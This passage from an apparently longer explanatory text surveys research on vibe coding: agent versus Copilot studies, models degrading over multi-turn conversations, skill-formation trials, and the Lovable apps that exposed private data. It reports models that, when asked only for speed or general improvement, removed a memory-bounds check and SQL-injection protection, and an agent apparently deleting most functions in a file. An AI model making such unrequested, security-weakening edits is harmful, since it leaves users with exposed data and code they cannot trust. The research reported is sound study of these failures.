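In April and May 2025, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with delegation by having 20 students use both and measuring how much they got done. All of the students used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code and answers questions in a chat panel, at least once a week, but none had used a coding agent. Fifteen of them had at least three years of professional programming experience.

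Each participant spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in random order. They did the same type of task with both tools: collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing program, or fixing a bug in one. The researchers picked problems that agents couldn't yet solve alone. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7, the model Karpathy used for MenuGen. Copilot users could choose among several models, including Claude 3.7.

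The 20 participants produced 5 correct solutions with Copilot (25 percent) and 12 with OpenHands (60 percent). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Participants who succeeded with Copilot spent an average of 25.1 minutes on the task. Those who succeeded with the agent spent 12.5 minutes of their own time, but the total was 27.9 minutes including the agent's working time. Delegation therefore required less of their attention but did not finish the task sooner. They could do something else while the agent worked, although some only waited, and one wrote of "just kind of sitting there".

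The saving in attention is less certain than the difference in correct answers. The averages include only successful attempts, so they compare 5 people with 12, and they weren't all solving the same problems. Nobody solved either of the data-analysis problems with Copilot. The researchers also measured time differently for the two tools. For Copilot they counted all the time from start to finish, while for OpenHands they counted only the time between the agent stopping and a new message starting it again. The OpenHands figure therefore excludes time spent reading the agent's final code if the participant has nothing more to ask, which is an important omission for anyone who wants to know how long careful delegation takes.

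In the recordings, Copilot users ran the code themselves and had to set up the right version of Python and the packages the program needed, which took one of them about eight minutes. OpenHands users asked the agent to run the code, explain its changes and fix what was wrong, and hardly any of them had to think about the setup. This matches the division of work in the login example and Karpathy's experience with MenuGen.

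Participants said that the agent let them do things they couldn't have done before and took less mental effort. But 55 percent said they understood Copilot's output better, while a smaller share said this of the agent's output. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). One participant had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another complained of getting ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. On average, participants rated the agent as more competent than a human programmer but still leaned towards staying with Copilot.

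Three of the study's four authors worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, which is a reason for some caution, although they report the unfavourable results plainly. The agent's advantage in finishing tasks has probably grown since, as models have improved. But the study doesn't address the main problem with the login. The researchers graded solutions by whether they met the task's specifications, so a login that accepted valid tokens and refused corrupted ones could have been marked correct even with "mysecret" in the file.

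Later work has looked at agents in real projects, where other people decide whether to accept the code. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines how developers with different levels of experience delegate work to agents, then review, change and test the output. It cites studies of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, which found that more developers were using agents but projects were less likely to accept the agents' changes when the task was complex. Acceptance is a rough measure of quality, since a maintainer can reject good code or accept bad code. Unlike a test, though, review gives a person the chance to reject a line such as `SECRET_KEY = "mysecret"`.

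## Experiments on long conversations with a model

In the login comparison, the chat helped the person remember earlier decisions, but only while the session lasted. Models have no memory between prompts. If the person decides on the third turn to match payments by user ID, that decision affects the tenth turn only if the model's input still includes it, either in the conversation or in code that implements it. Otherwise the person or the tool has to supply it again, which is why co-piloting works best in short sessions.

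Length is only part of the problem. In experiments since 2025, models did worse when they received a request in pieces than when they received it whole, even in conversations far shorter than the limit. In other experiments, models introduced security faults into code when they revised it repeatedly.

### How a context window fills up

Suppose each turn adds 4,000 tokens to the conversation, counting the prompt, any pasted code and the model's answer. The range of context windows that Sapkota and colleagues gave in 2025 went up to 32,000 tokens. A window of that size is full after 8 turns, and a million-token window is full after 250:

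32,000 / 4,000 = 8

1,000,000 / 4,000 = 250

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already had million-token context windows in 2025. But 4,000 tokens per turn is low for a coding agent, because every file it opens and every error message it reads goes into the same window. An agent that takes in 40,000 tokens per request fills a million-token window after 25 requests.

Because the software resends the conversation each time, the model also processes far more text than the conversation contains. Over n turns, the total is

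4,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = 4,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

The total is 144,000 tokens for 8 turns and 125.5 million for 250 turns. Companies often charge less for text that the model has just processed, but that text still takes up room in the context window.

Once the window is full, the simplest option is to drop the oldest messages. The decision about user IDs then disappears, although any code based on it remains in the project. The tool can also have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which works if the summary includes the decision. Or it can keep the old material outside the window and search it when needed. Sapkota and colleagues describe agents that combine a short working memory with this kind of retrieval. A search for "payment" could still miss a note about sign-in that affects payments.

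### Giving a request in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a request arrives bit by bit. The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of language models and split each into pieces. The first piece gives the overall goal, and each of the others adds a detail. A model did most of the splitting. The researchers threw out an instruction if its pieces, joined back together, produced less than 80 percent of the original score, and they checked the rest by hand.

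They then ran each task in three ways, giving the model the original instruction in one message, all the pieces as a list in one message, or one piece per turn. In the turn-by-turn version, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The model being tested could ask questions or offer an answer at any point. Only its best answer counted, so it had several chances to be right, compared with one in the other two versions.

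The six tasks were writing a Python function, querying a database, calling APIs, solving arithmetic word problems, describing a table and summarising a set of documents. The 15 models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind MenuGen. With ten runs of each combination, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several turns. The average loss was 39 percent of the original score. These are the results for Python functions, as average scores out of 100:

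| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |

Rewording explains little of the loss, since across all tasks the models kept about 95 percent of their score when they received all the pieces at once. A full context window doesn't explain it either, since most tasks took fewer than 8,000 tokens in total and none took more than 20,000. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction in two was enough to cause a loss.

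Laban and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less consistent. They used the ten runs of each task to calculate two numbers:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model tries ten problems ten times each and gets 60 of the 100 runs right. If it solves six problems every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. But it might instead solve nine of the problems in six or seven runs out of ten. Its aptitude and unreliability are then both 90, because it can solve nine of the problems but none of them reliably.

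The real results were closer to the second pattern. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. When the instruction was given in pieces, a good run and a bad run of the same task differed by about 50 points on average. Someone who gets a broken function from a long exchange might therefore get a working one by sending the same messages again.

### How an early guess survives

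One of the coding tasks is to write a function called `below_zero`, which takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether a bank balance ever goes negative. In the split version, the user first asks only for a function that checks if the account is ever below zero. In later messages, the user adds that the input is a list of whole numbers, that the balance starts at 0, and that the function should return True or False.

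Here is an invented example of how things could go wrong. After the first message, the model doesn't know where the starting balance comes from, so it guesses that the rest of the program will supply it. Each later message nearly fits the code it has already written. It makes a small edit each time and ends up with this:

```
def below_zero(balance, transactions):
    balance = 0
    for amount in transactions:
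        balance += amount
        if balance < 0:
            return True
    return False
```

The loop and the starting balance are right, but the function still requires a balance as its first input, which is left over from the guess. The call `below_zero([1, 2, -4])` should return True but fails because an input is missing. A model that had all the details at the start would have had no reason to include the balance as an input.

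Anyone who ran this code would get an error message and could paste it back to the model. Other guesses, like the one about email addresses in MenuGen's payment code, cause no error in an ordinary test.

The conversation logs fit this explanation. On the code and arithmetic tasks, models that gave their first answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when a model answered, so this doesn't prove that early answers cause the failures. The answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python functions were 27 percent longer than those written from complete instructions, as you'd expect if the models were patching old code instead of starting again. The models also neglected the middle of the conversation. After eight turns of the summarising task, 20 percent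 of citations were to documents from the last turn, and only 8 percent each to documents from the second and third.

The simulated user differs from a person who is vibe coding in ways that could make the results either better or worse than in real use. It never ran the code, so the model never got an error message, which is the main thing a co-piloting user sends back. It also never forgot a requirement or changed its mind. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse, but that seems less certain for code, because users can easily report crashes.

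The size of the effect probably also depends on the request. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a translation task two sentences at a time, the models didn't do worse, since the earlier sentences could stay as they were. Adding a contact page to a finished website is similar, but letting several people share one account changes the assumptions behind the sign-in, payment and settings code.

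*FronTalk* (2026) is closer to vibe coding because it tests models on building web pages through conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.1 when it got the whole task in one turn and 42.0 over several turns. These conversations can exceed 100,000 tokens, and Claude did well in early turns but much worse as the text grew longer. Trimming the text with a stricter token limit raised its multi-turn score only to 47.8.

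### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated its experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. The loss shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

By autumn 2026 the problem had almost gone away for short Python functions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of Laban's tasks. The table compares four of their models with GPT-4.1's scores from the 2025 experiment:

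| Model | Python, whole | Python, in turns | Database, whole | Database, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 97 | 73 | 93 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 88 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 | 93 | 94 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 | 95 | 93 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 | 99 | 99 | 42 |

The comparison between years is rough because the newer study used a different simulated user and scored only the final answer. Still, GPT-4.1 lost 24 points on Python, and the newer models lost between 0 and 9. The researchers suggest that progress in conversational and agentic coding may explain the smaller losses. Some of the gain could also come from memorization, since the Python problems are public and the first message includes the function's name. Database queries show no improvement, which matters for vibe coding because most apps that store anything need them. The study didn't include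 Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5.2.

The study mainly tested what happens when users change their minds. In some conversations, the user proposed a change and then either accepted or rejected it. For the Python tasks, the change was a new name for the function. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93 when the user accepted the new name, the same as with no change, and 85 when the user rejected it. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99 to 44 when the user accepted the new name. Claude Sonnet 5's score didn't drop with the new name, but it fell from 88 to 58 when the user only asked two questions about the existing name.

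Junle Chen and colleagues think that models treat things mentioned earlier as still in force. Across ten models and all the tasks, they found the rejected idea in 60 percent of the new wrong answers that appeared after a user had rejected a change. Their check counted comments and explanations as well as working code, so some of those answers may have mentioned the idea without using it. But people who are vibe coding try things and drop them all the time ("make the header blue, no, go back"), so this test is more realistic than one in which the user reveals one fact per turn.

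Agents that can run code seem to handle long conversations better, at least when they don't get stuck. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. Over seven turns, a scripted user revealed details, corrected earlier ones and switched from one task to a related one. GPT-5.5 fixed 86 percent of the bugs when it got the whole request at once and 80 percent over seven turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86 to 84 percent. Those drops are three bugs and one bug out of 50, so they could be due to chance.

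GPT-5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero. It kept reaching its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching and reading files. Two other models also scored zero. Switching tasks was the hardest kind of change in most of the tests, and that alone was enough to reduce GPT-5.1's score to zero.

Better training may close more of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models on their own behaviour when given complete instructions, and concludes that this can largely fix the problems caused by details arriving late.

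### Code that gets worse with each revision

Each new conversation also starts from the code the last one produced. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly revises the same code. They began with ten samples in C and Java in which scanners and experts had found no vulnerabilities. The samples performed sensitive tasks, such as checking login tokens, hashing passwords and building database queries.

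GPT-4o revised each sample ten times. Each round started from the code of the previous round, and no person stepped in between. The researchers did this with four kinds of prompt, which gave 400 revised versions, and then looked for vulnerabilities with scanners and by hand. They found 387:

| What the prompts asked for | Vulnerabilities | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
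| Better speed or memory use | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvements | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one case, the prompts asked for speed, and the model immediately removed a check that stopped the program from writing outside its own memory. In another, the prompts asked only for improvement, and by the second round the model had simplified some database queries and removed the protection against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form. As with the weak login secret, a manual test could easily have missed both faults.

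Asking the model for better security made the code safer overall in about 27 percent of rounds, mostly in the first three. Later rounds tended to add subtler faults, such as homemade encryption in place of a standard library.

The result for new features is not very surprising, because more code has more places for faults. A human programmer who added ten features without review would probably introduce some too, but Shukla and colleagues had no human group for comparison. They found that vulnerabilities rose with the complexity of the code (r = 0.64). The result for the speed prompts is more worrying, because those prompts told the model to keep the program's behaviour the same. The abstract also reports a 37.6 percent rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the paper doesn't show the counts behind that figure.

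The set-up was also harsher than most vibe coding, because each prompt required another change whether or not the code needed one. People usually ask for something specific and stop when it works. The experiment covered ten samples and one model. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found a similar problem in 96 sequences of revisions, with a degradation rate of 28.6 percent even when the prompts included explicit requests for stronger security. Both experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may well do better, as they do on split Python tasks.

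### Starting again and keeping notes

Laban and colleagues advise users to give up on a conversation that has gone wrong and start a new one with all the requirements in the first message. Their own results support this. They compared several ways of giving GPT-4o the same information, on four of the six tasks:

| What GPT-4o received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | 93.0 |
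| All the pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message listing all of them | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received a complete list of requirements in a new conversation, and 76.6 when it received the list at the end of an old one. The main difference was the earlier conversation with its wrong answers, which lowered the score by about 14 points. Smaller fixes helped much less. Warning the model that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised the score by about one point. Even when the model's word choices were made as predictable as possible, its unreliability was still about 30 points.

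To save typing, the user can ask the model to write the list of requirements before starting again. They should read it first, because the model may have included a wrong guess as a requirement. They should also delete abandoned ideas rather than mark them as abandoned. Junle Chen and colleagues found that even in a single message, proposing a change and then withdrawing it lowered the average score from 91.7 to 84.2.

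People need to know what they want before they restart a conversation or delegate the work. Many co-pilot because they can't describe the app until they've seen a version of it. They could use one conversation to work out what they want and a new one to build the app.

Written project notes can carry decisions from one session to the next. The person keeps a file in the project with notes such as "the user ID identifies a customer" and "secrets come from the server's settings". The tool adds this file to the prompt at the start of each session.

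The evidence that notes help is indirect. In one test by Tack and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote database queries for a user who switched tasks. Restating the full current request on every turn raised its score from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent when it got the request all at once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also reduced the loss by having a go-between rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models on arithmetic problems to keep a short running memory in place of the full conversation. These models did better than ones that had the whole history.

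Tack and colleagues' restatements, however, were always correct because they came from the researchers' own record of what the user wanted. Real notes go out of date. If MenuGen's notes had still listed email as the way to match payments after Karpathy switched to user IDs, every new session would have started with the old mistake.

Neither remedy repairs the code. If the model removed a security check in an earlier revision, a new conversation starts from code without the check. Shukla and colleagues recommend that a developer review the code after every revision, and that no one allow more than three AI revisions in a row without a review. They didn't test either rule, and chose three because vulnerabilities accumulated in later rounds. If the person already knows about a check, an automated test for it is probably safer than a line in the notes, because the model can overlook the line,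 but the test will fail if the check disappears.

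## Two experiments on what the person must know

Reviewing code and testing it for missing security checks take some knowledge of programming, but much of the appeal of vibe coding is that it seems to require none. Researchers at ETH Zurich examined which skills are associated with building better apps by prompt alone. A trial at Anthropic measured how much programmers learn about an unfamiliar tool when a model helps them use it.

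### Building apps without seeing the code

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 university students in Zurich build small web apps by prompting. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course, had used language models for programming, and had advanced English. About half were studying engineering or technology.

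The researchers built a platform for the study that showed a chat beside the running app. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, and the platform blurred it as it appeared, so the students could tell that the model was working but couldn't read what it wrote. They could return to an earlier version of the app if a change went wrong. This was strict vibe coding, and the students did all the testing by hand.

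Each student had three tasks: rebuild a meal planner, add features to an app for organising courses, and rebuild an app whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. They explored a working sample app rather than reading a written specification, because they could have pasted a specification into the chat. The platform alerted them if they had missed any of the app's features. They then had to describe what they had seen.

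One of the researchers scored every feature on a four-point scale without knowing who had built the app. Colours and layout didn't count. The average score was 45 percent of the maximum and the best was 83 percent, although some students were close to a solution when time ran out.

The students also took three tests. The computer science test used pseudocode, which resembles code but isn't written in any particular programming language. For the writing test, they explained a technical concept to an educated reader outside their field, and two people graded each essay independently.

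| Test | Format | Correlation with app score | Correlation after controlling for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 12 questions, 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing | An essay of 300 to 450 words, 20 minutes | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| General reasoning | 16 puzzles, 12 minutes | 0.35 | |

### What the correlations mean

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for:

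computer science: 0.386² ≈ 0.15

writing: 0.290² ≈ 0.08

Computer science knowledge accounts for about 15 percent of the variance in app scores, and writing for about 8 percent. Together they account for 21 percent, nearly the sum of the two, because students who did well on one test were only slightly more likely to do well on the other. Other factors, including general reasoning, time pressure and luck with the model's output, account for the remaining 79 percent. A student one standard deviation above average in computer science could expect an app score about 7 points higher out of 100.

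Students who reason well might do better at all of these things, so the researchers also controlled for the reasoning score, in effect comparing students who did equally well on the puzzles. The correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 and remained significant (p = 0.005). The correlation for writing fell to 0.19, just short of significance (p = 0.066). This difference is weak evidence that writing matters less, because the two correlations are close and each has a wide margin of error. The reasoning test was also fairly unreliable, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the influence of general ability.

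Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science helped people who never saw any code because it teaches them to break a problem into parts, or gives them a more precise vocabulary for prompts. The meal planner, for example, had to add up the cost and nutrients of the chosen meals and compare them with set limits. Someone who has never written a program might ask only for "the total" and not notice that it stays the same when the user adds or removes a meal, while someone who has might think to ask for new totals after each change. The study can't show whether this happened, but computer science scores did predict results on this part of the task (r = 0.32).

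The students' prompts give a better idea of how writing helped. An expert graded them for coherence, clarity and suitable complexity, without seeing the apps or the test scores. Prompt quality correlated with app scores at 0.48, more strongly than any of the tests did, and it could account for about half of the link between writing and app scores. But this may be partly because problems with the apps made the prompts worse. The expert graded each student's whole series of prompts for a task, and a student whose app keeps breaking will probably write a less orderly series.

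Writing mattered about as much for the app with meaningless labels (a correlation of 0.24) as for the course app (0.25). The researchers had expected it to matter most where the labels were meaningless, because the model couldn't fill in gaps by guessing what such an app usually does.

The researchers were also surprised that students who used language models more frequently tended to build worse apps (r = −0.26). These students also tended to write worse essays (r = −0.28). Heavy use may weaken people's writing, or people who find writing hard may turn to models more. The analysis was unplanned and relied on students' own reports of how often they used models, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it much. Still, the result counts against the idea that everyday practice with a chatbot is enough to make someone good at vibe coding.

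The study is correlational, so it doesn't prove that taking a computer science course would make anyone better at this. It also didn't include true beginners, and the difference between a student with one course and a person with none could be larger than any difference within this group.

The apps were also small, ran entirely in the browser, and were graded only on their visible behavior. The results therefore concern how well people can describe an app and spot its visible faults, not whether they would find hidden ones, such as a weak login secret.

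### Learning a library with and without AI

The Zurich students already had their knowledge when the experiment began. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how much programmers learn while a model helps them. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

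The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use AI and half to work without it. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. The first was a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the second fetched records and had to handle missing ones. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write the complete answer on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without using AI.

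According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 in the summary. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01), and because participants were assigned to the groups at random, the assistant very likely caused it.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This result depends partly on the design. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, and several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The researchers wanted to study how people learn Trio, so they added syntax hints for the main trial. Some people in the AI group also spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions. Even with the hints, 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of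 time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

The quiz tested concepts, reading code and debugging, which means working out why code fails. It left out writing code because a model or a web search can easily fix syntax. The gap between the groups was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't preregistered this breakdown, but they plausibly attribute it to participants without AI running into more errors during the task. The typical participant in that group ran into three, compared with one in the group with AI. Some of these errors, such as forgetting the keyword that makes a program wait for a result, came from misunderstanding ideas in Trio that the quiz also covered.

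Debugging is also the skill that got Lawson out of his loops of failed fixes.

### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use:

| What the participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the model write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had the model write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
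| Repeatedly had the model fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the model write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who repeatedly asked the model for fixes worked most like Karpathy in his first post. They learned the least and took the longest. Those who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored about as well as the group without AI. People who typed out the model's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing it didn't seem to help.

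These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. Someone who is curious about Trio will probably ask more questions about it and also remember more of the answers. The average difference between the two main groups is causal, but the comparison of patterns is only descriptive. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which uses the trial as evidence in its own study of practice with AI, makes the same distinction.

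Tamkin and Shen ran the trial. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding models, and Shen was in its fellowship programme. The main result is unfavourable to such products, so there is less reason to suspect commercial bias than if the trial had found that AI helped people learn. The finding about usage patterns suits the company better, because it implies that customers can avoid the problem by using the tools differently. Anthropic's summary recommends the learning modes in its own product and in ChatGPT, but the trial tested neither.

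The paper shows that people using AI learned less about one library, Trio, in about half an hour, as measured by a quiz they took straight afterwards. It's not known whether they would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. The paper doesn't show that AI slowed people down on average, or that anyone lost a skill they already had. The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, wrote that people were treating it as proof that AI "makes you slower and dumber", and questioned whether it proved that.

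### When an agent edits the code

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant, because an agent leaves the person with less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot by having 54 computer science students build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

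The agent users built a more accurate game in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. In a final task, everyone had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better at this, even though they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent users' poorer understanding largely offset their better starting point.

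How the agent users reviewed changes also seemed to matter. Those who let the agent's edits through automatically averaged 62 percent on the questions, compared with 78 percent for those who accepted edits file by file. Each group had only six or seven people, and the file-by-file reviewers had scored higher on a web development quiz beforehand. Their average was still lower than that of the students who had written their own code. The students knew that the agent left them with a weaker grasp of the code, but they still preferred working with the agent.

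Among the agent users, people with weak web development skills built games as accurate as those of people with strong skills. This seems to conflict with the Zurich study, in which computer science knowledge predicted better apps. The likely explanation is that Balepur and colleagues gave their students a written list of requirements, and 25 of the 27 agent users copied requirements into their prompts. The Zurich students had no such list. If this explanation is right, technical knowledge matters more when people have to work out exactly what the program should do, as they do when vibe coding their own ideas, than when somebody has already written it down.

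### Does vibe coding undermine the knowledge it needs?

Together, the Zurich and Anthropic results suggest that people need knowledge to direct a model well, but gain less of that knowledge if they let the model do everything. A newcomer who starts by vibe coding might therefore never become good at it.

The evidence doesn't go that far. The Zurich test measured a general understanding of how programs work, while the Anthropic quiz measured knowledge of one library. An experienced programmer who forgets the details of Trio can still describe an app clearly. If using language models reduced general knowledge of computer science, frequent users should have scored worse on the Zurich test, but they didn't (r = 0.001).

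Beginners may be more at risk, since they would lack a general understanding of programming as well as the details of a library. Neither study can settle this, because neither included complete beginners or followed anyone for more than a couple of hours. For someone who wants to learn, asking the model to explain its code looks like a worthwhile precaution, and the people who did so in Anthropic's trial took about as long as the group without AI.

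### What newcomers gain

Many newcomers, however, aren't trying to become programmers. Van Bokhorst and Suilen describe a journalism student who had never worked with code and, in an hour, built a tool for learning about misinformation. Participants in the Anthropic trial who didn't use AI wrote the program by hand, but without AI this student would probably have had no tool at all, so she had little programming knowledge to miss out on.

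Other students in the two lecturers' sessions had similar experiences. Most of a class of communication students in South Africa got a rough prototype working after the first successes encouraged the others. The journalism students had only an afternoon, but of the four groups they wrote the most about software becoming accessible to them. Some of the marketing students later chose internships or graduation projects focused on digital skills.

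The 107 reflections are good evidence that people without training can make something they value, and that this can change what they think they are capable of. They are much weaker evidence about learning. Half the reflections came from computing students, and only 7 of the 20 journalism students handed one in. The lecturers measured nothing before the sessions and don't know who continued afterwards. Students with two days and an open essay also wrote more than students with an afternoon and a form, and the lecturers at first mistook this difference for an effect of students' backgrounds on their experience of AI.

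Several students wrote that judging the model's suggestions would now matter more than memorising syntax. They are probably right, but it is easier to recognise the need for judgement than to have it. Research on this difference is scarce. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* found that 78 percent of the sources it examined on this question addressed novices or non-programmers. It recorded only whom each source addressed, so it could not report how novices and experts differ.

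*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compares people with different levels of programming experience in a survey of 162 people who vibe code. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. Those without training agreed most strongly that vibe coding let them build software they couldn't have built otherwise. All three groups had similar opinions of the code, which they considered useful for prototypes but often flawed.

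The groups responded to the flaws differently. People without training were more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. They were also the only group in which anyone said they never checked the code before using it, while about 45 percent of professionals said they always checked. These habits are self-reported, and the experience categories are imprecise. Of 96 participants who classified their experience twice, four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time.

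The survey also asked how much people programmed without vibe coding. Those who programmed more without it checked the model's code more often. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for this and two other measures of use, the group a person belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked. Among the people without training, 46 percent said they never programmed without vibe coding.

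## The Lovable apps that worked and exposed personal data

Lovable, a Swedish startup, sells vibe coding to people with no technical training. The customer describes a website or an app, Lovable's models write it, and the company puts it online. Few of these customers could judge the code by reading it, so they rely on trying the app out. In March 2025, two employees of a competitor checked 1,645 apps from Lovable's own showcase and found that 170 of them otherwise worked but let anyone read data that should have been private.

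### The scan

Matt Palmer, one of the two, worked in developer relations at Replit, which also sells a tool for building apps by prompting. In his *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), he says he came across the fault on 20 March in Linkable, an app that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He looked at the requests the page sent to its database, changed one, and got back the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. When he pointed this out on X, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and took the site down. Linkable later came back with a $2 fee.

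The next day, Palmer and his colleague Kody Low wrote a script to check the rest of the showcase. They got the list of apps from the showcase's own database, which had the same fault. The script opened each app's home page, recorded the requests that the page sent to outside services, and sent them again in a form that asked for every record. This worked for 303 endpoints (web addresses that accept such requests) in 170 apps:

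170 / 1,645 ≈ 10.3 percent

The records included names, phone numbers and payment details. Some endpoints returned the developer's own API keys for services such as Google Maps and Gemini. Palmer doesn't say how many apps exposed each kind of data. The share of faulty apps in the showcase may have been higher than 10 percent, because the script looked only at home pages and never logged in. The showcase wasn't a random sample of Lovable apps, though a company would normally choose its better ones.

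Replit had a commercial interest in this finding, but an engineer at Palantir found the same fault independently. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, reports that the engineer took 47 minutes to obtain home addresses, API keys and the amounts of people's debts from several apps on Lovable's recommendation page. The engineer posted about it on 14 April.

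### Why the owners saw nothing wrong

In a conventional web app, a program on a server sits between the browser and the database. When the browser sends a request, the program works out what the user is allowed to see and fetches only that. Albergotti compares this to delivering mail to people's homes. Lovable's apps worked more like a post office that lets everyone in and tries to stop them from taking each other's mail.

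These apps stored their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and the page in the browser sent requests straight to the database. Each request carries a key that identifies the app, and anyone can copy the key from the page. Supabase makes this key public by design, unlike the hard-coded secret in the login example, and the key gives access only to what the database's rules allow. Palmer at first thought the exposed key was the fault.

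The technical name for these rules is row-level security, or RLS. Each rule is a condition that the database tests for every row in a table before it returns or changes that row. Here is a rule for a table of user profiles:

```
CREATE POLICY "Read own profile"
ON profiles FOR SELECT
TO authenticated
USING (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

`SELECT` means the rule covers reading, and `authenticated` limits it to people who have logged in. The last line compares the ID of the person making the request with the ID stored in the row. If they match, the database returns the row. If RLS is off for the table, the database returns every row that matches the request.

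Suppose Ana builds an app in which people keep track of what they owe. So far it has three users, with one row each. Her account page requests the row with her own ID, while a stranger sends a request for every row:

| Row in the table | Ana's page, no rules | Ana's page, with rules | Stranger's request, no rules | Stranger's request, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
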